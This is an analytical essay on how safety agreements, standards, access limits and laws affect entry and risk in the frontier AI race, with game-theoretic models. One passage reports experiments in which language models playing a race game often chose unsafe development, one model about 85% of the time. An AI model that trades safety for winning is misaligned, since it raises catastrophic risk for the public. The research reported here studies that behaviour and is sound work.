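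Such sharing may not reduce the danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so helping it catch up could add to the risk. A capable and very hostile follower may cut corners to overtake the leader, so the shared risk can fall if it catches up.

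### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI combined several of these ideas in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that was close to success. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

If OpenAI had kept that promise, the effect on outsiders would have been close to that of a merger, with one rival gone and another stronger. In the running example, a newcomer's chances would have improved if OpenAI's help had brought the other project forward by less than 9 months. An entrant a year behind couldn't expect to receive the help, because the promise applied to a project ahead of OpenAI. The promise did give a newcomer with a real prospect of overtaking OpenAI more reason to enter, provided OpenAI judged the newcomer's project safe.

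The trigger would also have been hard to apply. If three labs all expected to succeed within 18 months, each would have a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would then have had to decide which lab was closest and whether its values were acceptable.

The promise was also expensive to keep. A lab that leaves an even three-way race gives up a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, and that chance is worth $33 billion in the example. If the lab counted a catastrophe as a $1 trillion loss, leaving would be worthwhile only if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by at least 3.3 percentage points. A nonprofit might accept that trade more readily than investors would. In the April 2026 principles that dropped the promise, OpenAI acknowledged that it is a much larger force in the world than it once was (Euronews, 2026).

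There is little sign that the promise affected entry while it was in effect. Former OpenAI leaders still founded three competitors in that period: Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. They may have doubted that OpenAI would keep its word, or expected never to qualify for its help.

A lab might step aside more readily if it kept a stake in the result. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) analyzes a related proposal, in which developers pledge a share of any extraordinarily large profits to good causes. The pledge narrows the difference between winning and losing, so developers have less reason to cut corners.

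In the model, a lab's dislike of a rival's victory ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the lab dislikes it as much as a disaster. The same scale applies to its dislike of the charitable donations. In one example, labs rate a rival's victory at 1 and the donations at 0.2, and the front-runner has a capability lead of 0.3 on the model's scale. The front-runner chooses a 30% chance of avoiding disaster without pledges, and 54% if every lab has pledged half its winnings.

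Bova and colleagues kept the number of developers fixed, but the pledge would also affect an entrant. In the running example, a pledge of more than about 16% would make entry unprofitable if it applied to everyone, because the prize would be worth less than $84 billion to the winner. However, their version takes effect only if every competitor signs, so an entrant could cancel the pledge by refusing to join and compete for the full $100 billion. Incumbents could avoid this by committing to the pledge whether or not the entrant signed, but then the entrant would be the only developer that kept everything it won.

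## Common safety rules and limits on access

An agreement can keep a newcomer out without slowing the incumbents, by making entry more expensive. In the running example, entry is worth $11.9 billion and costs $10 billion. If every frontier developer has to meet a safety standard that costs $3 billion, the cost of entry rises to $13 billion and the newcomer stays out. The longest lag at which entry is still profitable falls from 14.6 months to 10.7 months.

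A slowdown can reverse this. If two of the three incumbents also delay their arrival by 12 months, entry is worth $18.3 billion and the entrant comes in. If all three delay, six weeks each is enough, which is the length of Anthropic's postponement. That would raise the value of entry to about $13.1 billion, just above the new cost.

The $3 billion figure is hypothetical. Writing a safety policy and reporting incidents would cost far less. A rule that delayed each finished model's release by three months for outside testing might cost that much, since Anthropic spent about $1 billion a month on training, research and internal use in early 2026. For such a delay, $3 billion is an upper limit, because the developer can do other useful work while it waits.

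### Raising rivals' costs

Economists have studied the strategy of raising rivals' costs mostly as a threat to competition. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. The large firm loses money faster than its smaller rivals and recovers it only later, if at all. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if no rival leaves the market, because rivals with higher costs sell less. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

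In this model, a dominant firm sets the price and many small firms produce until one more unit would cost more than it sells for. When the small firms' costs rise, they produce less and leave more customers to the dominant firm. Raising those costs is profitable for the dominant firm if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. If a rule adds $4 to that average cost but lets the firm charge $6 more, it earns an extra $2 on every unit. The dominant firm gains nothing if customers would stop buying at the slightest price increase.

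Salop and Scheffman also cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of the *Pennington* case, about an industry-wide wage contract in mining. The contract raised every firm's costs, but it hurt small, labor-intensive firms more than the dominant firms, which relied more on machines. A rule that requires a large safety team could similarly hurt new developers more than incumbents if the incumbents already have one.

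Fixed costs, which a developer must pay however much it sells, matter most when it is deciding whether to enter. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, found that a firm can gain by raising every firm's fixed costs, including its own, by the same amount. The merger example from Salant and colleagues shows how. Three identical firms earned $9 million each, and would each earn $16 million if there were only two. Suppose each also has a fixed cost of $6 million, leaving it $3 million. If one firm obtains a regulation that raises this cost to $9 million for everyone, three firms can no longer make a profit. One leaves, and the other two keep $7 million each.

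The strategy is profitable whenever the gain from losing a rival is larger in a market with fewer firms, as it is in most standard models of competition among a few firms. The firm that uses it can even be less efficient than the one it drives out, but it must be confident that it will not be the one to leave. Hviid and Olczak argue that rivals will conclude that the firm plans to stay, since a firm that planned to leave would have no reason to raise its own costs first.

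In the running example, a new entrant reduces each incumbent's expected prize by about $4 billion. If the standard also costs each incumbent $3 billion, keeping the entrant out still leaves each about $1 billion better off. If the incumbents already meet the standard, each gains the full $4 billion. So an incumbent's willingness to pay for a rule is poor evidence that it wants the rule for safety reasons.

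A standard that reduces risk can also make entry more attractive. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10%, which reduces the value of entry to $10.7 billion. A standard that costs $1 billion and doesn't reduce the risk would keep the entrant out. If the same standard halves the risk, entry is worth $11.3 billion against a total cost of $11 billion, so the entrant comes in.

### Which costs fall hardest on small developers

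Anthropic could pay a fixed cost of $3 billion to meet the standard with less than a fifth of one quarter's revenue. The same cost would use up everything Safe Superintelligence had raised by April 2025, and it exceeds the $2 billion Thinking Machines raised in its funding round. If meeting the standard instead cost each developer 3% of its winnings, the entrant would expect to pay only about $360 million and would still enter. As with the windfall pledge, the percentage would have to exceed about 16% to keep the entrant out.

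Safety rules impose both fixed costs and costs that grow with the developer. A developer needs roughly the same tests for dangerous capabilities whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, and a secure building costs much the same in either case. Monitoring customers for misuse costs more as their number grows, and a duty to spend a set share of computing power on safety research grows with the research budget. Rules that require specific procedures are therefore likely to burden a newcomer more than rules that require a share of a developer's resources.

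### When shared safety work makes entry cheaper

A newcomer can avoid some fixed costs if the incumbents share their work. The Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic donors support a $12 million research fund. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), one of the fund's grants went to SecureBio for the Virology Capabilities Test. The test's 322 questions measure whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it, so a new developer doesn't have to hire virologists to write its own. The Forum has also published guides to setting risk thresholds, testing capabilities and arranging outside assessments.

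Labs could do more to help newcomers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists shared computing power for safety work as a form of cooperation that would support smaller labs. It also lists open technical standards and the disclosure of accidents and near misses, which would help other developers avoid the same mistakes.

These savings are tiny compared with the cost of entry. The whole research fund is about a thousandth of the $10 billion in the example. But shared work matters more if the standard is expensive to meet. If tests and methods from the incumbents saved the entrant $1.1 billion of the $3 billion it needs to comply, entry would be worthwhile again. An agreement that sets a demanding standard may therefore deter few developers if it also gives outsiders free access to the tests and methods for meeting it.

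### Who can join the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum shares some of its work only with its members. Under the terms in the Forum's *Membership*, a company must prove that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge the risks, have safety reviews that can delay or stop a release, and help fund the Forum's work for at least three years. DIGIT reported that when the Forum started, its existing members were to decide who could join and which models counted as frontier models.

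These terms have sensible safety reasons. Members exchange information that could help an attacker, so they need to trust one another, and a company without a frontier model has less to contribute. But under these terms, a newcomer can join only after it has built a frontier model, which is the hardest part of entering the market, and its future competitors judge whether it qualifies. Admission is a joint action because no single company controls it.

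Developers have not needed Forum membership to reach the frontier. In December 2025 the Forum's board had representatives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which Epoch AI counted among the five leading labs at about that time, had no representative on the board. xAI may never have applied for membership, so its absence doesn't show that the Forum turned it away.

The benefit most clearly limited to members is the information-sharing agreement that all of them signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives three categories:

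- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Threats, such as the methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model.
- Capabilities of concern, such as an ability to assist with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

Within a year, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to its *Progress Update*. Publishing a working jailbreak would help people who want to use it, so there is a strong case for restricting this information. The Forum has proposed a similar arrangement for tests of biological risk, in which some results would be public, some would be shared only with trusted experts, and some would stay inside the company.

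A newcomer has to find the same weaknesses by itself, perhaps after an attacker has found them. This makes its model less safe, but probably adds little to its entry cost. The third category could matter more for competition. Members who are warned that one company's model can now work alone for days also learn that this is possible, and customers pay for autonomy. The Forum limits the exchange to serious risks to public safety and national security, but few details of how the exchange works are public, so outsiders can't easily check how much commercially useful knowledge members share through it.

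The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies that are not members, beginning with other frontier developers, so a company like xAI would benefit before a start-up would. Governments could also pass on information. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described developers voluntarily briefing agencies about new capabilities and threats. An agency could then warn developers outside the Forum if its arrangement with the developer that briefed it allowed this.

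### Limits on learning from other companies' models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to share information about distillation attempts that break their terms of service, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, so the article relies on unnamed sources for their role. Those sources said the exchange remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law permits.

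The companies argue that a copy may lack the original's safeguards, including those that stop the model from helping someone make a deadly pathogen. They also have a commercial interest. US officials estimated that unauthorized distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in profit each year, according to a person familiar with the findings.

If distillation saves the entrant three months, it would be 15 months behind without it instead of 12. Its chance would fall to 9.8%, and it would stay out. The three-month figure is a guess, because the labs have not shown how much of the progress of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax depends on distillation. Enforcement is also difficult. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct extraction may be simple enough to stop, but that developers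 can also buy conversations with the models from third parties.

The underlying bans on distillation, such as Anthropic's, are unilateral, because each lab writes its own terms. Labs often allow distillation for products that don't compete with theirs. The safety argument fits these terms poorly because it applies to careless copies, while the terms restrict any competing model, even one whose developer would keep every safeguard.

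When each lab enforces its own terms, a developer that loses access to one model may still find another supplier. If the labs shared the names of customers they had blocked, that developer could lose access to every lab's models at once. Sharing only the technical signs of an attack would restrict access less, because each lab would still decide whom to serve. The kind of information the labs share may therefore matter more to a newcomer than their contract terms.

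### Releasing the strongest models to partners

Another limit on access is to withhold a model from the public and give it only to chosen partners. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. This gave the owners of critical systems time to repair security flaws before attackers had the same tool. Anthropic made the decision alone, but the exchange of technical information among Glasswing's members is joint action.

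How much this hurts an entrant depends on who the partners are. Suppose a new model speeds up any developer that can use it by three months:

| Who can use the model | Entrant's chance | Enters? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 11.9% | Yes |
| Only the incumbent that built it | 11.1% | Yes |
| All three incumbents | 9.8% | No |

Sharing the model with the other two incumbents hurts the entrant more than keeping it secret would. Sharing it only with hospitals, banks and power companies would help protect critical systems without giving the entrant's rivals this advantage. Rival labs also run software that attackers could target, so there may be good reasons to include them, but they could use the model to repair that software without using it for their own AI research.

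### Laws that spare small developers

Lawmakers can reduce the burden on newcomers by exempting them. Illinois' SB 315 sets its threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold in its final form. The version the legislature first passed, in 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models.

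The European Union's AI Act bases its strictest duties for general-purpose models on the model rather than the company's revenue. It presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the developer can contest this. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Felstead notes that such duties raise safety standards across companies in a coordinated way, without an agreement between the companies.

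The difference matters most to a well-funded company without a product. A revenue threshold would have exempted Safe Superintelligence, which raised its $3 billion without releasing one. The EU's test would apply once the company put a sufficiently large model on the European market, and New York's original test would have applied once it had spent enough on training.

In the running example, whether the developer enters depends on the type of threshold. Under a computing threshold, it would have to pay $3 billion before knowing whether it would win, so it stays out. If the threshold is instead based on revenue and only the winner crosses it, the developer would have an 11.9% chance of paying, which lowers its expected cost to about $360 million, and it enters.

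A revenue threshold doesn't help every newcomer. California's SB 53, which also sets its threshold at $500 million, counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a new lab inside a large technology company gets no relief. A smaller developer whose model passes the law's computing threshold also still has some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents.

An exemption can also put safety at risk. A start-up trying to close a 12-month gap has a strong incentive to skip tests, and a revenue threshold may leave it with fewer duties than the companies it is chasing. Its model could be as dangerous as theirs long before its revenue reaches $500 million. A computing threshold tracks the danger more closely, but it is still inexact because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation each year.

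### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission compared the companies' requests to moat-digging. He also said that they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a small group of commercially aligned companies write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has an interest in the outcome.

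The theory partly supports the critics, since incumbents can profit from a rule even when complying costs them as much as it costs everyone else. Their costs may also be lower. The Forum says it played a key role in developing frontier AI frameworks, which explain how a lab will manage severe risks. California's law now requires large frontier developers to publish one. Companies that had already done so needed to change little, while a newcomer has to write one from scratch, though it can use the Forum's published guides.

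The counterargument is that common rules relieve the competitive pressure to cut safety. Felstead makes this argument for cooperation generally. A developer that spends $3 billion on safety loses ground to rivals that spend nothing, but not to rivals that must spend the same amount. In the inequality from Askell and colleagues, a common rule lowers both the gain from cheating and the loss from being careful alone.

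This reply works only if the rule covers the developers that would otherwise cut corners. A standard that binds only the incumbents, such as the minimum controls in the White House's voluntary accord, leaves them under competitive pressure from less careful newcomers. Extending the standard to newcomers removes that pressure but raises the cost of entry. Covering newcomers therefore supports both the charge and the reply, so the fact that a rule excludes some developers does not by itself prove that its safety purpose is false.

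Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that AI firms don't have to coordinate to deliver safe products, as Mondaq reported. A firm willing to bear the cost can do this alone, but that doesn't answer the argument that doing so puts the firm at a competitive disadvantage. Kanter's objection is stronger against an antitrust exemption than against common rules, because a legislature can impose the same duties on every company without any agreement among them. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to discuss safety.

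The $500 million thresholds exempt most start-ups, which is evidence against the broad charge that incumbents designed these laws mainly to stop them. The capture charge is harder to dismiss for limits on access, which the companies set themselves. Small developers get no exemption from bans on building competing models, and they have no right to join the Forum or a partner program.

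## Whether fewer developers make the race safer

If a costly standard or a limit on access keeps the entrant out, three developers race instead of four. Most formal models of AI races imply that this makes a catastrophe less likely, but one implies the opposite. The models differ mainly in how much danger one developer's haste adds and how much of that danger the developer takes into account.

### Capability, safety and enmity

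Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). (Askell and colleagues drew on the 2016 journal version.) Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* is enmity, or how much a team dislikes a rival's victory, which Bova and colleagues also used in their windfall model.

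Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, so winning would be worth only *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)·*s*, where *e* is enmity. These values are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level of safety, or full safety if *Δ* exceeds *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's AI has a 40% chance of being safe. Additional teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the average lead, *μ*/(*n* + 1).

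If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all are equally likely to win. Cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut makes the team worse off only if it would have won anyway. That is less likely with more rivals, so teams in larger races take fewer precautions.

With *μ* at 1 and enmity at 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

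| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

As an exception, adding a team can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and in a larger field the winner is less likely to be weak. If *μ* is 4 instead of 1, a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. But a larger field also gives more of the weaker teams a reason to take risks. A fourth team makes almost no difference, and a fifth raises the risk to 4.0%.

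The risk is always lowest when the teams know nothing about one another, which seems to count against sharing news of progress. But these teams choose their level of safety only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time, and at intermediate levels of danger they need to see each other's progress to sustain a slowdown.

Reducing enmity can offset the added risk from another team. If capabilities are public and an agreement lowers enmity from 0.5 to 0.4 but attracts a fourth team, the risk is 54%, compared with 53% for three teams at the original enmity. This assumes that the newcomer is as friendly as the members of the agreement, which is probably untrue if its founder entered because she distrusted them.

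The model also assumes a new team is equally likely to be strong or weak, but the entrant in the running example starts a year behind. When capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams affects safety in the model, so keeping out a newcomer in fourth place would not make the race safer. With three level incumbents, that gap is zero, and the model already predicts that the winner will take no precautions.

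### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety slows a team down but takes no money. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead give firms limited resources to divide between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

When the number of firms exceeds the critical market size mentioned earlier, firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes the outcome safer when there are fewer firms than that critical number and more dangerous when there are more.

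A small example, separate from their model, shows one way this can happen. Suppose the share of its resources that a firm spends on speed is also the probability that its AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives first. A catastrophe costs every firm as much as a safe win would earn. Each unit of resources spent on speed gives a firm a 5% chance of arriving per year, and firms discount the future by 5% a year. If each firm does what is best for itself, the probability of catastrophe is:

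| Firms | 6 units of resources in total | 60 units in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 27% | 29% |

A firm that speeds up is more likely to win, but it also ends the race sooner and gives up anything it expected to gain if the race continued. With two firms, each expects to gain if the race continues. Extra resources increase that expected gain by bringing a probably good outcome closer, so each firm has more to lose by rushing and spends a larger share of its resources on safety. With six firms, each expects to lose if the race continues, because a rival will probably finish first and may cause a catastrophe. Extra resources bring that danger closer, which gives each firm more reason to rush.

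In this example the critical number is 3. In general it is 2 plus the ratio of the prize to the loss from a catastrophe. If a firm would lose ten times as much in a catastrophe as it could win, the critical number is 2.1, so three firms are already too many. If firms take extinction seriously, even a small field may therefore exceed the critical number.

A new developer competes with the incumbents for scarce chips and researchers, but it may also bring money that would not otherwise have gone into frontier AI. In the example, a fourth firm raises the probability from 25% to about 26% whether it takes its resources from the other three or brings its own.

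Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's three authors, told the Harris School of Public Policy that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The order matters because supporting a crowded field could make the race more dangerous. The paper also finds that a firm can make its rivals slow down by credibly committing to caution. Gan found that rivals may speed up instead if the prize is small compared with what the losers keep.

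### Why each lab accepts more risk in a larger field

Gan calculated how much an extra month would have to reduce the danger of development for a racing lab to accept the delay. In this model, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), where *H* is the cumulative hazard. Slower research can reduce *H* by giving safety research time to catch up. *V* is the amount by which *H* falls when every lab takes one month longer.

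Suppose one of *N* level labs arrives a month early. Its project carries one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so *H* rises by *V*/*N*. The lab gains in two ways:

- It collects its reward a month sooner, which is worth *r*, the monthly discount rate.
- It raises its chance of winning by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*², where *κ* is the contest sensitivity. Multiplying this by the prize *Π* and dividing by the lab's expected reward, *Π*/*N* + *B*, gives a proportional gain of *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Here *π* = *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*) is the prize's share of the industry's final value.

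The lab stops speeding up when the added hazard equals the gain:

*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

The right-hand side is the racing hurdle, the smallest reduction in the hazard for which a lab will accept another month of delay. Under a common rule the hurdle is *r*, because the labs take the whole hazard into account and a joint delay doesn't change who wins. With *r* at 0.25% a month, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the hurdle for three racing labs is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that.

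A larger field raises both parts of the hurdle. Each lab takes responsibility for a smaller share of the hazard and has more rivals from which it can win the prize. Gan's baseline gives these results:

| Racing labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to arrival | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
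| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

In the model, every lab reserves 5% of its computing power for safety, so none can spend more than 95% on capabilities. The fifth lab appears harmless only because four labs have already reached that limit.

In the table, going from three labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, but going from four to three lowers it by only 6. In the running example, if two incumbents merge without getting faster, the entrant stays in the race, so the number of developers falls from four to three. A government that counted only the incumbents would expect the risk to fall by 22 points instead of 6.

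The 75% risk is an assumption, not a forecast. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the other percentages depend on it. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are between 5% and 10%. If three racing labs face a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 points instead of 69, so having fewer developers can reduce the danger by much less.

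Other changes to the baseline affect the risk about as much as the number of labs does. If a head start were half as decisive, three labs would face a 49% risk. If each of the three had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the risk would be 54%, close to the risk with two labs that spend 5%. This is true even though the labs would respond by putting the other 75% into capability research. A government worried about four developers could therefore try to change how they behave instead of reducing their number.

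The baseline also assumes that an additional lab doesn't create any danger by itself. Each lab carries one *N*th of the hazard, so four labs working at a given speed are together as dangerous as three. In a second version of the model, each lab brings its own fixed hazard, and the hurdle becomes

*V* = 3*r* + 3*κ*(1 − 1/*N*)*π*.

With the baseline prize, this hurdle is highest with three labs. Adding a fourth lab lowers it from about 8.3% to 8.0%, so each lab does slightly less research. One reason is that each lab is less likely to win the prize but still keeps *B* if it survives, so speed adds proportionally less to its expected reward.

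The total risk still rises with each added lab in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs. If all four labs kept research at 50%, adding the fourth would by itself raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 84%. The labs instead slow their research slightly, which offsets only part of that increase.

### A model in which two is the worst number

Mattias Polborn found in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) that additional competitors can make a race safer. He later co-wrote the paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda that reached the opposite conclusion. In his earlier model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown threshold the technology destroys everyone.

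Losing the contest safely is worth 0 to a player, a catastrophe −1, and winning *v*. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk a bomb igniting the oceans. A player who would never accept any risk of catastrophe to win would have a *v* of 0.

All players choose the same restrictions, because the loosest player determines the danger and a player that is stricter than the others weakens itself without making anyone safer. A single developer is safer than two because it has no rival to beat. But if *v* is at most 1, the safest outcome that competitors can sustain is least safe with two players and becomes safer with each additional one.

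Polborn gives an example in which the risk rises in proportion to looseness. His formula for the probability of catastrophe simplifies to

(*N* − 1)*αv* / [(*N* − 1)*αv* + *N*(*N* + *v*)],

where *α* measures how strongly the contest favors the strongest technology. With *α* at 3 and *v* at 0.1, the probability is 6.7% with two players, 6.1% with three, 5.2% with four and 4.5% with five. In a larger field, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the player that causes it.

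Gan's and Polborn's baselines differ because a developer that goes further than the rest adds a different amount of risk in each. In Gan's baseline, that developer's project carries only a fraction of the industry's hazard, and the fraction shrinks as the field grows. In Polborn's model, one player can raise everyone's risk by the full amount, regardless of the number of players. A newcomer to Polborn's model that is no less cautious than the others also adds no danger, because all their technologies face the same threshold.

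Polborn's assumption fits a danger that depends on how powerful AI becomes, regardless of who builds it. Gan's second version fits dangers that each project creates separately, such as an accident in one lab or the theft of one company's model. Frontier AI probably involves both kinds. The separate dangers are a reason to prefer fewer developers, because each developer is another place where something can go wrong.

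Who enters may matter more than how many developers there are. In Polborn's model, the player with the highest *v* sets the level of danger for all players. If three players have a *v* of 0.1, adding a fourth with the same *v* lowers the probability of catastrophe from 6.1% to 5.2%, but adding one with a *v* of 0.2 raises it to 9.7%. An additional competitor is unlikely to be a random one, because the developers most willing to spend $10 billion on a small chance of winning may also value winning most.

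### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. Paired participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also increased the chance that the player would lose everything if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

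The researchers found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% risk groups, although they had predicted that a higher risk would make people more careful. People's general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. A later analysis of 338 participants found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence was weaker. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so other experiments need to confirm the results.

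If developers behave the same way, an entrant would take more risks because it starts behind, and the incumbents might then copy it. But the experiment doesn't test what happens when more players join, because every race had two. A player that lost everything also did not harm its opponent, so the experiment is better evidence about competitive pressure than about a shared catastrophe.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game in groups of two to five. Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the patterns differed between models. With no assigned personality, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When assigned a personality from the top of a six-level risk scale, it did so 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. GPT-5.4-nano,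 with no assigned personality, chose unsafe development about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

Pham and colleagues describe these results as exploratory and do not attribute them to the number of players. Changing the number of players also changed the payoffs. When everyone developed safely, each player earned 1 point per round with two players but lost 0.2 with five. These amounts are small next to the final prize of 100 points, but they make it harder to isolate the effect of adding a competitor.

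It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. When the researchers tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Such models are poor stand-ins for AI company managers, so the experiments don't settle the disagreement between Gan and Polborn.

### What more developers could contribute

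The strongest objection to a small field is that it concentrates power. If AI becomes as valuable as the developers expect, whoever controls the only frontier model could gain great influence over the economy and government. Customers and governments would have no other supplier if the developer raised its prices, censored its model or used it for political ends. A second or third developer would give them an alternative, though a few developers could still collude.

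None of these models includes this harm to the public. Enmity comes closest, but it measures only how much developers mind a rival's victory. Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' expected profits and leaves out gains and losses to customers and the public. A finding that having fewer labs makes catastrophe less likely therefore doesn't show that having fewer labs is better overall.

Whether the added safety of having fewer developers outweighs the harm of concentrated power depends heavily on the initial risk of catastrophe. Suppose concentrated power destroys a fraction *f* of the value the public would get from a safe outcome. In Gan's baseline, two labs avoid catastrophe 47% of the time and three avoid it 25% of the time, so the smaller field is better unless *f* exceeds about 47%. If having fewer developers instead lowered the risk from 10% to 8%, the larger field would be better once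 *f* exceeded about 2%. People who agree about the harm of concentrated power can therefore still disagree about competition if they estimate the risk from AI differently.

Rivals can also check one another. Researchers at one company can test another's safety claims, and employees who object to their company's decisions can find similar work at a rival. In these models, exposing a mistake has no value because the developers already know how risky their choices are. Independent evaluators could do some of the checking without another frontier developer. But if they find a serious problem, a government may hesitate to shut the company down when it has no other supplier.

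Another argument for having more developers is that they will try more ways of making AI safe. Suppose three developers use different methods, and each method independently has a 20% chance of failing. If they can test the methods before anything dangerous happens and all adopt one that works, there is a 99.2% chance that at least one method will work. If they can't tell which methods work, each will deploy its own, and there is only a 51% chance that all three will be safe, compared with 80% if they all used the same method. Variety therefore helps only when developers can detect failures early and are willing to copy a rival. Gan's model fixes the rate at which safety knowledge grows, and in Polborn's model nobody learns where the threshold is until someone crosses it.

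A careful newcomer might also overtake a careless leader, but neither Armstrong and colleagues' model nor Polborn's covers this case. The exception in Armstrong and colleagues' model is similar, since a larger field is more likely to include a team strong enough to win without neglecting safety, but the teams don't differ in how much they care about safety. In Polborn's model, the players all end up with the same restrictions.

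A safer newcomer brings limited benefit if it rarely wins. The entrant in the running example has an 11.9% chance of winning. In Gan's baseline, a fourth lab adds about 6 percentage points of risk. Even if only the winner's system could cause a disaster, the entrant's system would have to be about 50 percentage points less likely to cause one than the incumbents' systems to offset the added risk. If every developer's system is dangerous, a safe newcomer helps even less, because its victory does not undo the risks the others took. The argument for admitting a safer newcomer is stronger if it has nearly caught up, or if the incumbents would adopt its methods even if it lost.

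## Open-weight releases

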